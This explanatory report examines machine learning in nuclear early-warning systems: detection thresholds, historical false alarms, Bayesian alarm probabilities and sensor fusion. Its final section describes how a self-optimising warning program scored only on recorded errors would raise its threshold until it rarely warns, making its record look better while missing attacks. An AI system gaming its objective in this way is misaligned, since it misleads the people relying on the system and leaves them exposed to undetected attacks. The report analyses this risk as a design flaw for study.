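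Even this simple formula can miss missiles that rise close together, which matters in a nuclear attack. Suppose two missiles rise over the night sea, and one appears in one of the eight pixels surrounding the other. Seven of those pixels read about 10 and the eighth reads 110. The average rises to 22.5 and the standard deviation to about 33, which puts the threshold near 188. Both missiles now fall below the threshold because each raises it for the other. Engineers know this problem, and a common remedy is to leave the brightest neighbours out of the calculation, but someone had to anticipate paired launches before adding that step.

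Satellite wildfire monitoring uses the same idea. According to *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026), the standard products look for pixels that are hot compared with their local background, then apply rules written by people to exclude sunglint and hot ground. A missile detector needs similar rules, plus one to exclude fires.

### From dots to a warning

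The tracking step takes detections, each with a position and a time, and joins those that could belong to one moving object into a track with a speed and a direction. This removes nearly all random noise. At one false detection per million pixels, the chance that another appears within the same nine-pixel square in the next image is about nine in a million. In the million-pixel camera above, two in a row would happen by chance about once in 13 days, and three in a row about once in 4,000 years. Waiting for the third image takes 20 seconds.

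Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the many false tracks that American operators dismiss. Most presumably come from real sources of light that last for several images and seem to move, such as drifting glint, aircraft, exploding meteors and debris burning up in the atmosphere. A talk listed by the conference Astronomical Data Analysis Software & Systems describes software that finds a handful of exploding meteors each day among millions of lightning flashes recorded by weather satellites. It has three stages, each needing more computing power than the last, so the most demanding method, a neural network, runs only on candidates that pass the earlier stages. A warning system has a similar reason to start with the filters that need the least computing power.

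The software then compares the track with known missiles, using changes in the dot's brightness, colour and speed to identify its probable type. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives the example of checking a suspected launch against the infrared signatures of earlier ones. Space launches look the most like missile launches because they also use large rockets, some of which are converted missiles.

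A launch in August 2026 shows how satellite heat readings can distinguish a space rocket from a missile, and how long that can take. CIMSS's *Satellite signatures of the Roman Space Telescope launch* reports that a weather satellite detected the heat of a Falcon Heavy rocket at 11:26 UTC. At 11:32 it detected a second bright signature, when the two side boosters fired again to fly back for reuse, which no nuclear missile does. But by the time this clue appeared, six minutes after the first signature, many missiles would have finished burning. A published launch schedule, which is not sensor data, would have identified the rocket sooner.

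The software estimates the missile's launch point and impact area from its track and type. A single satellite measures only the direction to the missile, not the distance, so the software needs a second satellite or must assume the typical climb of the missile type it has identified. If it relies on that assumption, a wrong identification also shifts the estimated impact area.

The impact estimate stays rough until the engines stop, because the warhead's path depends on the missile's speed and direction at that moment. In a simple orbital calculation for a missile with a range of 10,000 km, each metre per second of error in the estimated speed moves the predicted impact point by about 6 km. A 1% error, around 70 metres per second, therefore moves it by more than 400 km. While the engines burn, the missile could come down almost anywhere along a strip thousands of kilometres long. A test flight,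 or a space rocket in its first minutes, can therefore look like an attack on a country under its path.

Finally, a radar searches for the object and uses echoes to measure its distance and speed directly, which considerably narrows the possible impact area. Clouds and sunlight no longer interfere, but satellites, space debris and pieces of the missile's spent booster can produce similar echoes. A contract summary on Inknowvation, a site that lists research awards, describes American missile-defence radars so powerful that they also track "non-threat objects and signals". The contractor, TSC, built learning software to reduce the effect of these objects and tested it on a stand-in for the real radar task.

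### Where learning could enter

Machine learning could take over the early steps entirely. Engineers can train a neural network on images with the targets marked so that it outputs the positions of likely targets, instead of subtracting a background and applying a threshold. Most open research takes this approach. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) surveys 1,035 papers on finding very small objects in infrared images, and about 64% of the methods use deep learning. At least 70% of the papers come from laboratories in China. The number of papers per year rose from 34 in 2022 to 320 so far in 2026.

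Machine learning can also help compare tracks with known signatures, which is roughly what the Space Force's false-track program does. An older method checks a track against a list of stored profiles. A trained classifier can also use combinations of features that nobody specified, but this makes it harder for an operator to see why it rejected a particular track.

Separating warheads from decoys is much harder. According to *Space-based Missile Defense*, a missile can release both as soon as its boost phase ends. Space has almost no air to slow a light balloon, so a balloon decoy keeps pace with a heavy warhead. Software would have to find small differences in how the objects tumble, cool or reflect radar. Training it would require the examples that a rival most wants to hide. Saltini and colleagues write that "we can assume" warning systems will use AI to combine sensor data for this purpose,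 but they cite no test or official document that shows it working. A warning system can do without most of this ability, because a warning officer mainly needs to know that an attack is coming and roughly how large it is, while missile defence must identify which object to hit.

Machine learning can also combine data from different sensors. A fusion program could, for instance, accept a faint infrared track because a radar track begins where it ends. In China's case, Richter and Tom worried that this could make the two sensors less independent.

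The least controversial use of AI may be monitoring the sensors. Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in the readings that point to a broken instrument. Such faults are common. In the fire-detection data of Rötzer and colleagues, about a fifth of all pixels were invalid and the program had to ignore them. Other detectors have pixels that flicker or fire constantly with nothing in view. A program that has learned how each pixel normally behaves can flag one that changes. It should probably only flag pixels, because a program that blanked out "faulty" ones without alerting anyone could also blank out a launch.

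### What open studies have measured

No open study from 2025 or 2026 covered here reports testing machine-learning software on satellite data from a nuclear missile attack, or even from a long-range missile test. The work closest to missile detection is on detecting aircraft, and the most realistic work is on detecting fires.

*Infrared Temporal Differential Perception for Space-Based Aerial Targets* (2025), from the Shanghai Institute of Technical Physics, adds simulated aircraft to backgrounds from a real satellite camera. Its program first records which pixels have changed by more than a threshold, which is again the average plus *k* standard deviations, calculated from each pixel's first few images. A neural network then combines this record with the ordinary images. Military systems may well also combine older techniques, such as thresholds, with neural networks.

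*Spatio-Temporal Residual Attention Network for Satellite-Based Infrared Small Target Detection* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) comes from the engineering university of the Rocket Force, the Chinese service that operates land-based nuclear missiles. It describes a network that uses five consecutive images and the differences between them. The network outperformed four other methods on simulated airliners. Its performance improved as the number of images increased from one to five and stopped improving after seven, which is some evidence of how much it helps to wait briefly for more images.

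Rötzer and colleagues, from the German company OroraTech, trained small networks on 839 real, unpolished scenes from the company's own satellites, each with at least one confirmed fire. A fire often filled a single pixel or less, and fire pixels made up 0.018% of the training data. The program had to fit on a small computer aboard the satellite.

| Study | Data | Targets found | False detections |
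|---|---|---|---|
| *Infrared Temporal Differential Perception for Space-Based Aerial Targets* | Real backgrounds, simulated aircraft | 99.3% | About 2 per 100,000 pixels, or 1.3 per image |
| Chang and colleagues | Simulated airliners in satellite images | 78.3% | 17.9% of all detections |
| Rötzer and colleagues | Real wildfires | Combined score of 0.744 | Included in the combined score |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the teams count errors differently. Chang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 14.2%, but their own formula gives 17.9%, since 82.1% of their detections were correct. The combined score for fires averages the share of fires found with the share of detections that were real. If the two shares were equal, the network missed about a quarter of the fires, and about a quarter of its detections were wrong.

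The 99.3% is less impressive than it looks because, at the same setting, a million-pixel image would contain about 20 false detections, compared with one at the fixed design rate described earlier. When the Shanghai team used larger simulated aircraft and changed almost nothing else, the same network found 98.3% of them with about 140 times fewer false detections per pixel. A single pair of detection and false-alarm figures is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform elsewhere. Bouwmans and colleagues make a similar criticism of the whole field, that the usual measures score the output and ignore how hard the images were. They conclude that no algorithm yet handles all the main difficulties at once.

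All three sets of data differ greatly from a missile attack, in ways that make detection harder in some respects and easier in others. The Shanghai team assumed that an aircraft gives off between 25 and 2,500 watts per steradian, a measure of how strongly it shines in a given direction. The figure for an intercontinental missile's plume in the orbital calculation was 10 million, at least 4,000 times as much. These detectors therefore have a harder task than spotting a big launch, closer to spotting a cruise missile. But the simulated aircraft fly steadily and in small numbers, and no enemy is trying to hide them. Only the wildfire study used entirely real targets, and it had the most modest result, partly because the fires and the computer were tiny.

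### Training without attacks

Engineers have no data from a real nuclear missile attack, so they have to train warning programs on other launches. American sensors detect thousands of launches each year, but these are only a partial substitute because most are presumably shorter-range weapons fired in wars. Tests of intercontinental missiles are rare, and a typical test is a single missile flying from a known site to a known range. Space launches are frequent and easy to label because their times are public. However, they differ from missile launches in ways a program might come to rely on, such as boosters that turn round and fly back to land.

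Simulation has to supply the rest of the data. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that data on launch signatures exist but may need additions for new or little-tested missiles. Engineers would model how the rocket's fuel burns and calculate what a satellite should record. Other software simulates the camera and the scene. A second summary on Inknowvation describes a proposal by Toyon Research Corporation and the Air Force Institute of Technology to use a tool called ASSET for American missile-tracking satellites in low orbit, where the satellite's own motion worsens the background clutter.

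Engineers can simulate launches to produce as many training examples as they like, in any weather, with every missile correctly labelled. But a classifier trained on these examples also learns the simulator's mistakes. If the combustion model made a new missile's plume 20% too bright in one infrared band, the classifier could learn to identify the missile by that extra brightness and then reject the real one. Testing it on more data from the same simulator would not reveal the error.

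The better test is to train a model on one source of data and check it on another. Chang and colleagues did this with their two collections of images, because operational data "often differ markedly" from training data. Adding 10% of the second collection to the training data greatly improved the results. This is encouraging for anyone who can obtain a little real data, but it also means that a model trained on one set of images performs worse on another, even when both are largely artificial.

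Engineers can simulate a mass attack in detail, but they have no recording of a real one to add to the simulated data or to check the simulation against. Dozens of plumes rising together would overlap in the image, and software would have to work out how many missiles lie within one blurred spot. Bouwmans and colleagues treat this as a separate problem with its own methods, and they say that ordinary small-target detectors are designed only to find a target, not to count several inside a spot. A program could pass every test on single launches without having been trained to separate overlapping plumes.

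## False alarms and how likely an alarm is to be true

No country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false. Five of these warnings are well documented. Three began with something real in the sky (the moon, sunlit clouds and a research rocket) that looked like an attack. Software that was better at telling missiles from other things might have prevented some of those. The other two began inside NORAD's computers while the sensors were detecting nothing unusual, and such software would have done little or nothing to prevent them.

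### The moon, sunlit clouds and a research rocket

The first American radar built to detect long-range missiles began operating at Thule, in Greenland, on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the moon and reported a possible missile attack. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a declassified Pentagon history, records that the system predicted no impact points. NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the warning had a stated certainty of 99.9%, and that accounts differ on whether the staff stayed calm or nearly panicked.

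Engineers then improved the radar's gating, which filters out unwanted echoes. The moon is about 80 times as far away as the most distant missile the radar could detect, so its echoes take about 2.5 seconds to return instead of a few hundredths of a second. A filter can use this difference to reject lunar echoes, but only if someone has thought to account for them. Whoever calculated the 99.9% figure presumably had not considered echoes from the moon.

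The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 also came from a new system, warning satellites that the Soviet Union had brought into full use only that year. Shortly after midnight, they reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that had to validate such reports. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, a missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. They think high clouds over the base reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Soviet engineers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep out reflected sunlight, but near the equinox it had the opposite effect.

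Petrov reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, which was a good guess but would have been wrong if the attack had been deliberately small. He also had no confirmation from radar (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). In the first minutes, that lack of confirmation was almost no evidence of a false alarm, because Soviet radars gave only about 15 minutes' warning and could not have detected the missiles until halfway through their flight.

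Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information", although Petrov is often credited with preventing a war. The alerts went up the chain of command automatically, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Better classification would clearly have helped, and the Soviet Union later improved it. Forden and colleagues report that from 1984 a second satellite apparently watched the same missile fields from a very different angle, and that engineers added filters for such reflections.

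On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket that a Norwegian and American team had launched to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was bigger than any of the more than 600 previously launched from the same site, and its path resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Russian officers had considered that one such missile might explode at high altitude to blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway's foreign ministry had told embassies about the launch five weeks in advance, but it gave a window of nearly four weeks rather than an exact day. Either the notice never reached the radar crews or nobody realised how large the rocket would be.

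President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) differ enormously on how dangerous the incident was. The former CIA official Peter Vincent Pry called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, while Podvig rated the danger three out of ten. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin on the day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the use of the briefcase afterwards. Several of the accounts agree that officers saw within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

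Better classification would have been of limited help here, because a program trained on 600 smaller rockets would also have had no example of one this large. A few more minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not a threat, and an officer who had the Norwegian letter could have established this sooner.

### Alarms that began inside the computers

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) indicate that NORAD was testing software that simulated such an attack, and that the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Newspapers had reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, and that explanation persisted.

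Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. But the other warning systems showed no launches, and NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

Better classification could have made this alarm worse, because engineers had designed the data to look like a real attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that there was "no mistaking the signatures of an all-out nuclear attack". The better a program was at recognising attacks, the more confidently it would have classified the data as one. NORAD needed a way to know where its data came from. It had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test site, which cost $16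 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

Seven months later, a hardware fault caused another false alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

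Within minutes every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, gives three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. SAC could check what the sensors had detected because the satellites and a coastal radar sent it their data directly as well as through NORAD. It received data from most of the other radars only through NORAD.

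The chip sat downstream of the computers that analysed sensor data, so better analysis would not have prevented the false alarm. NORAD instead added error checks to its outgoing messages, changed their format, and gave its staff a screen showing what the other command posts received. A program that looked for odd patterns in the messages might have caught the stray 2s, but the error checks are a much simpler way to stop the same fault. The diagnosis was not entirely certain. Hart and Goldwater write that the fault recurred on 6 June when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration, but in July the defense secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests.

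Accounts differ on how dangerous the 1980 false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war and that people had corrected the machine's error. Brown likewise relies on "human safeguards" in the documents that the National Security Archive published. The political scientist Scott Sagan objects that officers might have reacted differently if the false data had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. His objection seems right, because the people who caught these errors did so when sensors showed no attack and politics were relatively calm. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data.

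*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes training an algorithm on past false alerts so that it could give frightened leaders reasons to believe a new alert is false. The famous cases are poor training data because there are only a handful, each had a different cause, and engineers fixed each cause afterwards. There is far more data on lesser events. NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, mostly about real sensor detections, and a program could learn a lot from those. It would still be weakest on new causes of false alerts, such as the moon in 1960.

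### What a single alarm is worth

Suppose an alarm sounds and nothing else is known. The chance that it is true depends on how good the sensor is and also on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack given alarm) = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The prior, *p*, is the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm. The sensor raises an alarm with probability *d* on a day with an attack and *f* on a day without one.

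This example assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack each year and a sensor that detects 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm a decade. These inputs are illustrative, and no government has published real ones. Over 100,000 years there would be about ten attacks, and the sensor would detect 9.9 of them on average and raise 10,000 false alarms. An alarm is therefore true 9.9 times in 10,009.9, or about 0.1% of the time, even though the sensor is excellent.

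Dual phenomenology makes an alarm more likely to be true by requiring independent sensors to agree. If a second sensor of the same quality, fully independent of the first, must also raise an alarm on the same day, both would detect 9.8 of the ten attacks. On each of the first sensor's 10,000 false-alarm days, the second has a 1 in 3,650 chance of also raising a false alarm, which gives 2.7 false double alarms. A double alarm is therefore true about 78% of the time.

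The 78% figure assumes that the two sensors produce false alarms independently. If 1% of false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors, there are 100 more false double alarms, and the figure drops to about 9%.

An alarm is more likely to be true in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If leaders think the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 10,000, an alarm from a single sensor has about a 27% chance of being true.

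| Chance that the alarm is true | Ordinary day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two independent sensors | 78% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 9% | 97% |

In the crisis column, the shared cause raises the chance that a double alarm is false from about 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 36, although its effect looks smaller there. The crisis figures assume that false alarms are no more frequent than usual. If military activity made them ten times as frequent, the 27% figure would fall to about 3.5%.

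Counting alarms by the day is crude, since two sensors watching the same missiles should agree within minutes. Requiring both alarms to come within the same half hour makes accidental coincidences much rarer and raises the 78% to 99%. The 9% barely changes, because a shared cause sets off both sensors at about the same time.

One false alarm a decade is also a low estimate compared with 1979 and 1980. Over 18 months of that period, Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference", and GAO lists five of those. One concerned a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and another a real Soviet training launch whose path at first seemed to extend to the United States. The final step was a conference that included the president, and none had been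 held by late 1980. If each threat assessment conference counts as a false alarm, a single alarm at that level would have had about a 0.003% chance of being true. The count of five is slightly too high, because on 3 June the duty officer called the conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The fixes helped with those particular faults, but GAO reported in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

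People who hear "99% detection" tend to think that 99% of alarms are true. This mistake, the base-rate fallacy, is well known in computer security, where nearly all network traffic is harmless. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reviewed detectors of hacking attempts more than 20 years after a researcher first warned about the problem in that field. Most of the machine-learning detectors it covered still raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless events. Network events and days of missile watching are not comparable units, but real cases are rare in both fields, so even an error rate that sounds low can produce many more false alarms than true ones.

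### Where to set the alarm

Bayes' rule gives a probability, and someone still has to decide how high it must be before the system warns. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies a Bayesian model to the attack on Pearl Harbor, frames this as a balance between a false alert and a missed one, given how much time the response needs. Leaving timing aside, the balance has a simple form. Warning is the better choice when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than the expected cost of warning:

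P(attack given data) × cost of a miss > P(no attack given data) × cost of a false alarm

The sensor data enter through the likelihood ratio, *L*, which is how many times more probable those data are during an attack than at other times. By Bayes' rule, the probability of attack divided by the probability of no attack equals *L* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Substituting this and rearranging gives the threshold:

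warn when L > ((1 − p) × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (p × cost of a miss)

With the illustrative inputs, an alarm from one sensor has a likelihood ratio of about 3,600. If two independent sensors both raise an alarm, their ratios multiply to 13 million, but the combined ratio is only about 350,000 if the sensors share 1% of their false alarms. The table shows when each ratio would justify a warning.

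| Situation | Ratio needed | One sensor | Two sensors, 1% shared | Two independent sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, equal costs | 3.65 million | Silent | Silent | Warn |
| Ordinary day, a miss costs ten times as much | 365,000 | Silent | Silent, narrowly | Warn |
| Crisis day, equal costs | 10,000 | Silent | Warn | Warn |
| Crisis day, a miss costs ten times as much | 1,000 | Warn | Warn | Warn |

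The sensors are identical in every row. Only *p* and the costs change, and engineers can measure neither of them.

The prior, *p*, is a belief about another government's intentions. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* defines probability in this setting as a degree of belief, and history constrains it only loosely. The absence of attacks in the 66 years since Thule opened is statistically compatible with a yearly chance as high as about 4%. At 4% a year, a single alarm on an ordinary day would be true about 30% of the time instead of 0.1%. In practice, leaders and intelligence agencies estimate *p*, usually without writing it down. Sankaran describes NORAD as assessing satellite and radar data "in the context of the prevailing geostrategic intelligence", and that context is roughly what *p* stands for. Officers who raise *p* because of political tension, and then also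 cite the tension as confirmation of the alarm, count the same evidence twice.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the military responds to it. Starting bomber engines does little harm and may save the aircraft, so SAC could sensibly do it on weak evidence. Even that carries a risk, because the other side may notice. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and an American official could not promise reporters that Soviet officers would never react to an American alert with one of their own.

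The balance is very different for launching missiles, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while a country that missed an attack would still have its submarines. A leader who considers a false alarm 100 times worse than a miss needs a ratio of 365 million on an ordinary day, far more than two independent sensors provide. In a crisis the same leader needs a ratio of one million, which two independent sensors provide but the pair with shared causes of false alarms does not. A government with few submarines and vulnerable silos could weigh the harms the other way without any mathematical error. STRATCOM's commanders in effect chose two values of this threshold when they chose "assured" warning for forces overseas and "unambiguous" warning for the homeland.

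Machine learning can hide these choices. Engineers who train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events build in a prior of 50%, whether they mean to or not. If the classifier then reports a 97% chance of attack, the likelihood ratio implied by that result is only about 32. With the illustrative prior for an ordinary day, the chance of attack would be about 1 in 110,000. Engineers can correct the output for a different prior, but only if someone gives them a value for *p*.

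### When two sensors feed one model

Dual phenomenology makes false alarms rare because the chance of two independent sensors both giving one is the product of two small chances, so anything that triggers both sensors makes a false alarm much more likely. Some of these shared causes have nothing to do with software. A test missile or a research rocket gives off heat and reflects radar, so both sensors will correctly report it, but their agreement does not show that it is an attack.

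A learned model that combines data from both sensors can add shared failures of its own. Suppose the satellites record a pattern that the model rates as a million times more probable in an attack than without one, and the radar detects nothing when missiles should be in view. A radar that detects 99% of attacks misses 1%, so the lack of a detection divides the ratio by about 100. The resulting ratio of about 10,000 is enough for a warning on a crisis day in either version of the table. Dual phenomenology would give no warning, because it requires both sensors to detect an attack.

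The model's result is correct if the figure of one million is correct. In September 1983 that figure would have been badly wrong, because the people who built the system did not know that clouds could reflect sunlight at that angle. A model might also have treated the five reported launches as five independent pieces of evidence, although the same sunlight caused all of them. Requiring both sensors to agree protects against this overconfidence by limiting how much either sensor can contribute. The analysts Richter and Tom say that China may already lack that protection.

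Sensors can also lose their independence in less obvious ways. If a satellite detection directs the radar software to search an area and lowers its threshold there, the radar finds more faint missiles, but it is also more likely to report noise when the satellite is wrong. If one simulator generates the training data for both sensors, its errors affect both. A single fused assessment also passes through one set of computers before it is displayed. In 1980 officers exposed the bad chip by comparing NORAD's numbers with data that had not passed through NORAD, which they could not have done with only a fused number.

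There is still a serious case for fusion. A simple agreement rule ignores most of what the sensors measure, whereas a fused model can require the radar track to begin where and when the satellite track predicts. If the predicted patch of sky is a thousandth of what the radar watches, accidental matches become about a thousand times rarer. Fusion can also estimate a rocket's path better than either sensor alone, and officers needed a better estimate for both the Norwegian rocket and the Soviet training launch of 1980. The Soviet remedy after 1983 relied on comparing views from different angles, and Wainstein and his co-authors valued satellites partly because they would provide evidence for or against the radars' reports. If the probabilities in a fused model are right, statistical theory guarantees that no other rule misses fewer attacks for the same number of false alarms.

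It is very hard to establish whether these probabilities are right. With the illustrative inputs, a double alarm on an ordinary day is more likely true than false only if fewer than about 1 in 1,400 false alarms have a cause that sets off both alarms. At that rate, and with one false alarm a decade, engineers would expect to wait about 14,000 years to see a shared one. They can learn about common failures from lesser events and deliberate tests, but they cannot directly measure whether the alarms are independent enough. They have to design for independence, for instance with separate sensors, software and lines to the command post.

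A fused model can fit into such a design if it does not replace the separate assessments. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, thinks AI could reduce close calls, but wants leaders always to be able to check its conclusions against independent sources. He also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. This would protect against a fault in one training set, but less well against a natural effect missing from all of them. Showing a plain infrared result and a plain radar result beside the fused one takes little computing power. Getting officers to look at them when the fused result has a high confidence score is harder, because people tend to accept a machine's output.

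## What goes wrong when a warning system optimises its own performance

Engineers could try to correct a warning program's probabilities by letting it learn from its own record. The program produces an output, for example by labelling a track "real" or "false". Somebody later establishes what the track was, and this provides the feedback. A formula scores the labels against the facts, and an optimiser changes the program's settings to improve that score. The changed program then sorts the next tracks, and the loop repeats.

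*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a complete loop of this kind for detecting attacks on websites. Security analysts add labelled events to a database or correct existing labels. Each day the system measures its accuracy against the whole database. If accuracy is below 90%, the system trains new models and replaces the old ones, with no step for a person to approve the change.

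That system averages its accuracy across event types, so rare attacks count as much as common harmless traffic. With two types, a model that labelled everything harmless would score 50% and trigger retraining within a day. But this safeguard only works if the database contains examples of attacks. A nuclear warning centre has no examples of a real attack, so harmless events would be the only type in the average and the same model would score 100%.

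The simple loss function for a warning program, a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, has the same weakness. In peacetime the program records no misses at any setting, so the loss depends only on false alarms and is lowest for a program that never warns.

This applies fully to a program that judges whether an attack is under way, but less to one that separates missiles from clutter. The second kind of program can learn from real missiles it failed to detect, though only from the types that countries fire in tests and regional wars.

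### A threshold that drifts

The numbers in this example are invented. A program scores every object it examines and warns if the score is above a threshold. Scores for noise follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and scores for attacking missiles follow one with a mean of 6. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The program scores one object at a time, 150,000 times a day.

| Threshold | False-alarm chance per look | False alarms | Attacking missiles detected |
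|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 in 1,000 | About 200 a day | 99.9% |
| 4 | 3 in 100,000 | About 5 a day | 97.7% |
| 5.5 | 2 in 100 million | About 1 a year | 69% |

Suppose engineers start with a threshold of 4. An optimiser can remove every false alarm from the record by moving the threshold just above the highest noise score so far, which after a year would typically be about 5.5. The program would then miss 31% of attacking missiles instead of 2.3%, but its record would look better, because false alarms would fall from about 1,700 a year to one and recorded misses would stay at zero. The threshold would keep rising after that, since nothing in the data would ever cause the optimiser to lower it.

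A mass attack would probably still set off a warning, because the program would have to miss every missile for the attack to go undetected. If the missiles' scores are independent, the chance of missing all of ten missiles is about 1 in 130,000. The danger is greater with a very small attack, such as the single high-altitude explosion that Russian officers had considered before the 1995 alarm. It is also greater if one cause, such as an unfamiliar plume, lowers all the scores together.

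Engineers can add simulated attacks to the feedback so that the optimiser learns to avoid missing attacks, but too many simulated attacks cause false alarms. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) trains a program to detect spying on a method of sharing secret keys. If the program were rewarded only for catching spies, it would learn to abort almost every exchange. Half of its training episodes therefore contain no spy, and it is penalised for aborting those.

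In the missile example, with an equal mix of attacks and noise and equal penalties for misses and false alarms, the best threshold is 3, halfway between the two means. Compared with a threshold of 4, this raises detection to 99.9% but produces more than 40 times as many false alarms.

A government might reasonably choose a threshold of either 3 or 5.5. The threshold formula for weighing misses against false alarms gives 5.5 if both errors are equally bad and noise outnumbers attacks by about three million to one. In a self-optimising system, though, the threshold depends on the mix of drills and ordinary days in the data, so rescheduling the drills could move it.

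Drills also have to resemble real events. *Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) found that models trained only on simulated gas plumes did poorly on real plumes recorded by an imaging instrument, apparently because the simulated plumes were not varied enough.

The search for radio signals from alien technology is an even closer parallel, because nobody has confirmed one and detectors have to learn from artificial examples. Imran (2026), in *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, tested one such detector without retraining it, by adding 15,000 artificial signals of ten shapes to real telescope recordings. The detector found 55% of the signals it was designed to find. It also raised a false alarm on 63% of one type of interference, because it could only test whether a signal resembled its training data.

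### Events that barely affect the score

An objective can leave out the most important cases because they are rare. Weather forecasting offers good evidence of this, since record-breaking weather eventually occurs and researchers can check the forecasts against it.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with Europe's leading physics-based model. Across all weather over land in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller average errors. The researchers then looked only at weather more extreme than anything in the training data for that place and month, including 162,751 heat records. The physics-based model was more accurate for these records at almost every forecast range. The AI models underestimated the heat, and their errors grew as temperatures rose further above the previous record.

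The training objective may be part of the reason. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) points out that training a model to reduce its squared error over the whole globe tends to penalise extreme forecasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance of winds of 60 metres per second and a 90% chance of 20. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 24, which is close to the more likely outcome and useless as a warning of the extreme one.

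The usual scores may not reveal the problem. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained an AI weather model after removing all data that contained tropical storms of roughly Category 3 to 5. The retrained model forecast ordinary weather about as well as the model trained on all the data. In tests on all 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, however, none of its forecasts realistically reached the storms' actual strength. When it started from a storm that was already very strong, it forecast that the storm would weaken. A control model trained with the same amount of data removed at random did fairly well, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

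When the researchers removed strong tropical storms from the training data for only one ocean, the model could forecast such storms there much better than when they were removed for every ocean. It had evidently learned from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics had not helped, although their air pressure was just as low, because they work differently.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the AI model FGN located about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025 more accurately than Europe's physics-based system did. FGN still tended to underestimate peak winds, which the physics-based system predicted more accurately.

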